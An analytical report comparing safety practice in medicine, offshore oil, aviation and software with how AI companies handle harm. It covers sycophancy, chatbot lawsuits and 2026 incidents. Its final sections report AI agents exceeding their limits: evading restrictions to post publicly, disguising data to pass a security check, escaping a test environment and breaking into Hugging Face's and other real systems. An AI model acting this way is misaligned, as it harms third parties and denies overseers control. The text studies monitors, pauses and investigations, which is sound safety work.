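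A group that had analysed more than 50,000 reports from family doctors and other primary care replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. It agreed that collecting more reports does not cure under-reporting, but said that careful analysis of existing reports can yield lessons. Both sides may be right, since finding a pattern in 50,000 reports can help investigators decide where to look. Language models have made it much easier to analyse that many reports, but not to redesign a ward or persuade a company to delay a release.

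Software companies have an advantage over hospitals because their systems can record events automatically, without relying on a nurse to fill in a form. But like hospitals, they must decide in advance what counts as harm, and they need someone with the time and authority to investigate the recorded events.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

A regulator that requires a safety case makes the operator argue that its system is safe, instead of waiting for incidents or writing detailed rules for inspectors to check. This is useful for new technology, where nobody may know enough to write good rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

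Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after 167 people died in a disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and gas leaked and exploded. The platform had a written permit system to prevent such mistakes, but the crews had not followed it properly. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

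Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence. If such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of having none in the 34 years since 1992 would still be about 18%. At about the same time, Britain also required emergency valves to shut off the pipelines feeding a platform, and moved safety oversight away from the energy department, which also promoted oil production. Every operator had to comply, so there was no comparison group like the one in California. The safety case may well have helped, but nobody seems to have separated its effect from those of the other changes.

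The evidence of how safety cases fail is clearer. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence the year before. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that this safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. The company had left many hazards unresolved, and the officials responsible accepted the result.

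Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case knew its conclusion before it started. A useful safety case begins with a search for ways the system could cause harm, and an unresolved hazard stops the work until someone deals with it. The people who design and run the system write the case, because they can act on what they find, and an independent reviewer must be able to reject it. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind authors what they were looking for. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

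Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI because it starts when a model is finished and argues that tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed its test flights. They want a safety case to start with the design and continue until the system is retired.

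They also find that some AI safety cases are missing arguments. One published template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A proper case would also explain why that evidence would have looked different if the system were dangerous. CrowdStrike's reasoning had the same weakness when it relied on four updates that had caused no problems.

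Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases are bad for how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a product is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, as the Nimrod team did. Feakins and colleagues answer that a properly made case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start. But a company under pressure to release may not make its case properly, so requiring one helps only to the extent that a reviewer can reject it.

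### Does liability make manufacturers careful?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, even without a regulator telling it how. But users can often prevent accidents too, and compensation gives them less reason to try, which economists call moral hazard.

Suppose an aircraft crash costs $1 million, and the manufacturer and the owner can each spend $6,000 on a precaution that makes a crash one percentage point less likely. Each precaution saves $10,000 on average, so both are worth buying. If the law makes the manufacturer pay the full cost of a crash, the owner has no financial reason to take its precaution. If the law splits the cost evenly, each would save only $5,000 by spending $6,000, so neither has a financial reason to take precautions.

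In 1994, a US law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Manufacturers had faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier, and two of the three largest had stopped making small aircraft. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the cut-off to measure how owners and pilots responded when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

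*Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, reports that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%. Owners retired older aircraft and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts. An earlier version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), found a reduction of about 11.5%. Rerunning the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 showed no such drop, as expected if the real law caused it.

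The effect on deaths is less clear. The 2008 version estimated that the change would have prevented about 58 deaths in a year like 1993, but the estimate assumed that fatal accidents fell as much as others. The same paper found a fall only in minor accidents. Tabarrok's later summary also reports a fall in major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

The study relies on the manufacturers' care being fixed, so it cannot show whether liability makes them careful. They had designed and sold the aircraft at least 18 years earlier, while they were still fully liable. Helland and Tabarrok point this out, and they also warn against generalising from aviation, where regulation is heavy and owners have plenty of safety information.

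Liability can also backfire by keeping older, less safe products in use. Small-aircraft manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) estimate that this increase reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. The estimate depends on attributing the fall in sales to liability, but a recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s also discouraged buyers. The mechanism is still plausible, and strict approval rules can do similar harm by delaying safer products.

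Software differs from old aircraft in ways that favour liability. A company can keep changing its software after selling it, so an exemption for old versions might remove the company's reason to repair them. Victims also often never chose the product. A pedestrian can do little about the software in a passing car, whereas a pilot who loses the right to sue can take fewer risks, for example by not flying at night.

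For irreversible harm, liability is useful only if it changes what a company does beforehand. That incentive is weakest where the harm is largest, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $100 million, so liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance can raise this limit somewhat.

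### Software as a product in European law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people do not have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. According to EUbusiness, they can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data.

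Under the Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety while it still controls the product. Older products stay under the old rules, but Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. A company therefore has a reason to test its updates as carefully as its first release.

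However, the Directive leaves large gaps. Only people can claim compensation under it, so it would not cover a company's loss, such as the $500 million that Delta blamed on the CrowdStrike outage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. Harm from a model that is still in testing may also fall outside the Directive, because the model is not yet on the market.

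The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), incidents involving AI agents have revived the argument over liability, including who should answer for harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back.

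Researchers could use the start date to test whether liability changes how software makers behave. They could compare products released just before and just after 9 December, as Helland and Tabarrok compared aircraft younger and older than 18 years. The comparison will be harder with software, because frequent updates may bring many of the older products under the new rules.

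## How have AI companies handled harm from released language models?

AI companies have mostly relied on ship-and-fix to handle harm from language models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew one bad update within five days. Fixes have done less to address harm that develops in private conversations, and users and families have filed dozens of lawsuits over that harm. Companies can't withdraw a model once they have published it for anyone to copy.

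### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment draws on what it learned from offering access to GPT-3, an early language model, from June 2020. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues wrote that they had focused particularly on propaganda campaigns. They stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, but the misuse was often of another kind, such as spam for dubious medical products or racist role-play. As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of the model's answers because propagandists had been known to write long articles. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

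Existing tests of language models missed much of this. Some consisted of multiple-choice questions, although customers were using GPT-3 to write.

This is good evidence that developers can't list every misuse in advance. OpenAI also learned its lessons with fairly little harm, because it began with a small group of users, ran the model on its own computers and could cut off anyone who abused it.

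OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, adds two arguments. The first is that releasing slightly better models every few months, instead of a far better one all at once, gives society time to adapt. The second is that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, because OpenAI now expects a "continuous world" in which each system is one point in a long series. If progress came as a single leap, developers could only rehearse for it and treat weak models with exaggerated caution.

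For that to work, progress has to be gradual and lessons have to carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, says that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones.

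Even a small improvement in a model can cross a threshold. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and the current model can manage nine of them. A successor that is only slightly better may manage all ten, even though a year of experience with the first model included no successful attacks.

OpenAI's 2025 text allows for some exceptions if a model's risks become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. The company might then test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed.

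### Who has to prove what?

The same text gave GPT-2 as an example of the old, exaggerated caution. OpenAI had withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released larger and larger versions over nine months. Brundage, who worked on the release and has since left the company, objected in March 2025 that this was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He said none of it depended on expecting a sudden leap.

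Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the text treated concerns as alarmist and required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage seems right about the history. On the burden of proof, OpenAI could cite the same text's principle that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. But that principle doesn't settle what the company should do when its evidence is mixed, which is when the burden of proof matters. OpenAI decided to ship in such a case about seven weeks later.

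Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI was "reckless experimenting on the public" in a way no other industry could. The comparison with other industries is overstated, since American carmakers certify their own cars. Medicines support the critics better, because a drug company has to convince a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Drug companies also learn from use in stages, since their trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and grow from there. However, the volunteers know they are in a trial, and someone outside the company can stop it from moving to the next stage.

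Defenders of iterative deployment have some good arguments against requiring drug-style trials for chatbots. A trial can test a drug for its stated use, but people use the same chatbot for tax questions, homework and grief. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to one ChatGPT model in its first year. Trials also miss rare and delayed harms, and patients suffer while they wait for a drug to be approved.

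The first two replies show why regulators shouldn't simply copy drug trials. They are weaker arguments against requiring any outside permission, because a regulator could examine one serious risk, such as how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, and agree in advance on the tests each update must pass. The drawbacks of delay are a strong argument against requiring permission for a model that sometimes gives clumsy writing advice, but a weaker one when the harm is permanent and the company would learn something by waiting.

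### What it means to patch a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. The model then answers many prompts, and the engineers score its answers with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. They adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

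When the resulting model behaves badly, a company has four main ways to repair it.

| Repair | What changes | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The system prompt, a text the model receives before each conversation | The model may not follow it consistently |
| Filters | A separate program that flags or blocks requests and answers | Misses unusual wording and blocks harmless questions |
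| Further training | The weights | Can change behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Rollback | The whole model, back to the previous version | Brings back the previous version's faults |

Fixing a language model is quite different from correcting a line of code. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their crash to one missing input field and then show that the correction worked. No single number in a model makes it flatter people, so engineers often have to guess at the cause from how they trained it. They also can't easily confine a repair to one kind of conversation.

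Tests cover only a tiny share of what users will type. If testers hold 10,000 conversations and see no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 as 500 million people a week. If each had one conversation like those in the test, up to 150,000 people a week could get a dangerous answer. Real conversations also run for hours or resume over months, which makes them harder to imitate in a test.

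### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Most of the evidence before the release had been favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests. Users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares it with the old one. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

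OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

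The A/B test was poor evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that had helped train the model. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to please its raters will do well on a test that counts their ratings. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had similarly failed because it was built on the same wrong assumption as the update it checked.

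By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but the rollout had taken only a day and the problem took about three days to become clear, so nearly everyone already had the new version. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people. OpenAI did not say how many users came to harm, and a rollback can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

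OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Simon Willison, a software developer, had found the company's first statement thin, but the second reminded him of a good outage post-mortem (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

The company then changed how it decides on releases:

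- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, can now block a release even if the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy has its own test before release.
- Hands-on testers' impressions count for more.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The first of these is the most important because it moves the burden of proof in the direction Brundage wanted. A tester who feels uneasy but has no numbers to support the concern can now, at least in principle, delay a release to hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI's managers still make the decision, and the company gave no outsider the power to enforce the new rule.

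### Lawsuits over deaths

Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from allegations in lawsuits and the companies' replies. Courts have ruled on whether some cases may proceed, but the rulings described here do not decide whether a chatbot caused a death.

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. As a result, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), courts may treat Character.AI as a product, subject to product liability law.

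In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, agreed to settle with Garcia. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. The Therac-25 lawsuits had also ended in settlements. Settling a case compensates the family but ends what may be the only inquiry into what went wrong.

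Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the tragedy was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that, before releasing GPT-4o, the company removed a safeguard that automatically ended such conversations.

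OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. According to an account reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also attributed the harm to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm.

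The 200 flags and the 100 referrals could both be accurate. If so, the company's systems repeatedly detected the danger and responded with messages that the user could ignore. The misuse argument is weak on safety grounds, whatever its legal merits, because a company can easily foresee that some of its hundreds of millions of users will be suicidal. American regulators took a similar view of drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot.

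Other cases followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. A court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought Raine's and other cases together in San Francisco. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December.

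A central question in the San Francisco cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from product liability and leave the families with claims such as negligence. The European Union has avoided this dispute for new products by including software in its product liability law.

Some suits concern harm to other people. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs in the first suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 more suits from students, teachers and others who were there. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge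 refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that it had promised safety it did not deliver (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

| Case | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Dismissed in January after an agreement to settle |
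| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending, one of 33 coordinated suits |
| Federal murder-suicide case | Deaths of a man and his mother | Judge let it proceed in April |
| Tumbler Ridge | School shooting in February 2026 | Seven suits filed in April, 30 in September |
| State attorneys general | Safety claims and children's data | Florida sued in June, eight more states in October |

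The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. Worldwide, about nine in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A chatbot could contribute to some of these deaths and prevent others. Measuring the net effect would require a careful comparison, but chat records can still show whether a safeguard failed in a particular case.

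### Safeguards added afterwards

In August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would change its newer model, GPT-5, to more readily direct people in crisis to help, and announced plans for parental controls. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI's change is closer to an interlock than OpenAI's because it doesn't rely on the model detecting that a particular teenager is in danger, though the company still has to know which users are under 18.

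OpenAI's changes leave more to the model's judgement. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts in March 2026. He died in April, a year after Adam Raine. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's 2025 safeguards did not prevent the same kind of failure.

A good interlock is harder to design for a chatbot than for a radiotherapy machine, because turning off a beam leaves the patient no worse off, while cutting off a conversation may leave a desperate person alone. Emergency services also could not respond if companies reported every user who seemed at risk. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. A company therefore needs a threshold for passing a case to a trained person, and enough staff to review the cases that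 meet it.

OpenAI gave the usual ship-and-fix answer to a lawsuit over a student's fatal overdose. A spokesperson told reporters that the student's conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is "no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Retiring a faulty version protects later users if the new one doesn't have the same fault, but it doesn't answer a claim about the version the student used.

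### Models that nobody can recall

All these repairs work only if the company runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. The developer can later release a corrected version and delete the original from its website, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working. The developer can't see how people use those copies or cut off someone who abuses them. Only people who want the safer version will switch to it, so the correction won't stop anyone who prefers the dangerous one.

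People who download a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, often with far less computing power than the original training took. Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked that nobody could have rolled back an open model, which is true of copies already downloaded. This might not matter much for sycophancy, but if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, no later correction would make up for the release.

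Developers of open models have serious arguments for publishing them. Mark Zuckerberg set out several in 2024, when Meta released the weights of a large model. Outsiders can study an open model and find faults that its maker missed. Hospitals and companies can use it without sending private data to anyone, and no single firm controls the technology. Users who run their own copy can also refuse updates they don't want, such as one that makes the model sycophantic.

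Defenders of open models also argue that a release should count as dangerous only for what it adds to the models and information people already have. This is a good argument for a model no more capable than those already available, but a much weaker one for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. Each release also adds to what people already have, which makes the next one look less significant.

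Since nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, the safety work has to come before publication. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a developer thinking of sharing weights should consider a reasonable range of ways a malicious user could modify the model. Before OpenAI published open models that August, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that others might do. Such a test is limited to the methods the researchers know, and other people will have years to find better ones.

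A developer can also stage an open release by offering the model on its own computers first, learning from several months of use, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI staged GPT-2 differently, releasing smaller versions first. Both approaches let the developer stop before the largest irreversible step, though use on the company's own computers won't show what people would do with the safeguards removed.

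## How have AI companies handled failures before release?

AI agents are models that run commands, use websites and work for hours without a person approving each step. They can damage other people's systems before release, while a company is training them, testing them or letting its own staff use them. Their developers therefore can't treat the release date as the start of the risk, as they can with a chatbot that only answers questions and does little harm until people use it. Uber's test car similarly killed a pedestrian while Uber was still developing its self-driving service.

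In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported failures of this kind. Their first fixes mostly closed specific gaps, and each company cut off live internet access in its training or tests only after further failures.

### Failures in staff use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry that spring. OpenAI then allowed limited use inside the company and monitored the model's actions.

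One task OpenAI gave the model came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it, where earlier models had given up.

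OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no serious harm because it revealed only a training trick. If the model had posted a customer's private data, withdrawing the post would not have undone the leak either.

In another case, a security check blocked the model as it tried to obtain other systems' private answers. The model disguised what it was sending and told its user why. OpenAI noted that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

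OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. If the monitor detects possible evasion of a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, these safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

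OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That conclusion is reasonable, because the company limited who could use the model, watched for problems, stopped when they appeared and tested the fix before continuing. But the method only works if the first failure is mild, and OpenAI was partly lucky that this one was mild.

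The evidence for the repair is also fairly weak. OpenAI designed the safeguards with the replayed failures in mind, so the replay is little evidence of how they would handle new failures. The company did not say how many sessions the clean weeks included. If there were 1,000, the true rate of serious evasion could still be about 3 in 1,000. Users can also let the model continue after a warning. They need that option because the monitor raises false alarms, but false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, as Therac-25 operators did when they kept pressing P.

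### The Hugging Face incident

On the day it published this account, OpenAI traced a much worse failure to its own models. During tests of their hacking ability, several models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the dates.

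| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and going online without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to similar activity in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
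| 4–7 July | Agents' activity put an internal service out of action | Took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Did not yet know that its models were responsible |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the cause | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |

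Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code collections. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. Both companies could replace stolen passwords, but Hugging Face could not undo the copying of its private code.

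The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, which may be why the alert did not worry them, since a model that is supposed to hack will set off security alarms. But the alert came 14 days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and stopping one test would have been a minor disruption for OpenAI. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

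But stopping the test would probably not have been enough. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, and agents were online again within a day of the restart. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, much as AECL had corrected the fault it suspected after the Hamilton accident. A pause helps only if someone uses it to find out what else could go wrong. The people in charge in July were poorly placed to do that because they did not know what the team had seen in May.

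OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards in its released products, to measure the models' full capabilities. That was a good reason to turn off filters that refuse to help with hacking, since they would have distorted the results, but not to go without monitoring that only detects unsafe activity. OpenAI concluded in its report that the safeguards in its products would have identified the intrusion as unsafe.

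### Who investigated?

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about five weeks after its first public statement. CrowdStrike, which released the faulty update of July 2024, helped check the findings. OpenAI also invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. They had worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report.

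The outside investigation was a clear improvement on the Therac-25 accidents, which no official body investigated. But the outside team focused on what the models did, and OpenAI's technical report focused on technical lessons. OpenAI was still reviewing its own handling of the warnings. This left the company to examine its own decision and determine why people who had seen the danger let the test continue, which is the most useful question for prevention. An aviation investigator would have examined that decision too, without needing the company's invitation.

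Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents. State investigators can force a company to answer questions, but they are looking for violations of the law, so staff have a reason to say as little as possible.

METR has since proposed a more regular arrangement. According to The Decoder, companies would log cases in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, and the most serious cases would be investigated in more depth. The proposal resembles Macrae's advice to hospitals to collect fewer reports and investigate more of them properly. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

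### Pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job which could safely restart. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

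Pausing training as well as release makes sense because agents act during reinforcement learning and can learn bad habits from it. Sabin reports that OpenAI had found cases of models receiving rewards after cheating, which may have made them more likely to cheat again.

A second reason for the pause was Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released, and also during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

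OpenAI also changed its rule for responding to alarms. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security limit, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is probably the most important change of the summer because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June responders decided that a genuine alarm did not justify stopping, but under the August rule it would have been reason enough if it concerned such a limit.

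OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it watches, so a $1 million job would need another $200,000. This expense suggests that OpenAI wants to do more than look careful, since it could have done that with something cheaper. OpenAI requires the monitoring when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

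OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access despite the August measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls that followed, including training frontier models with no live internet access.

One of these controls works much like an interlock. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system itself fails, the models also stop. Its speed would have made no difference on 27 June, when nobody decided to use it, so an automatic stop is more valuable. OpenAI's system now halts a job by itself if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news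 report.

OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that these models had found several kinds of weakness, including new paths to the internet. Like the hazard search Google's engineers adopted for their own services, this can find weaknesses before a model in training does. But the next model may be able to find weaknesses that today's strongest model can't, so OpenAI has to repeat the search and allow some margin for what it misses.

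### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days after OpenAI's first statement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of the models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was still connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar incident in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

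A model in a hacking exercise might attack a real company because it believes everything it sees is part of the exercise. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic described its incidents as narrow. Each involved a single copy of the model, which kept to the exercise, never hid what it had done, and in some cases tried to stop. That makes the incidents less worrying than a group of agents working together. But the experiment suggests that telling a model where the exercise ends is not a reliable safeguard.

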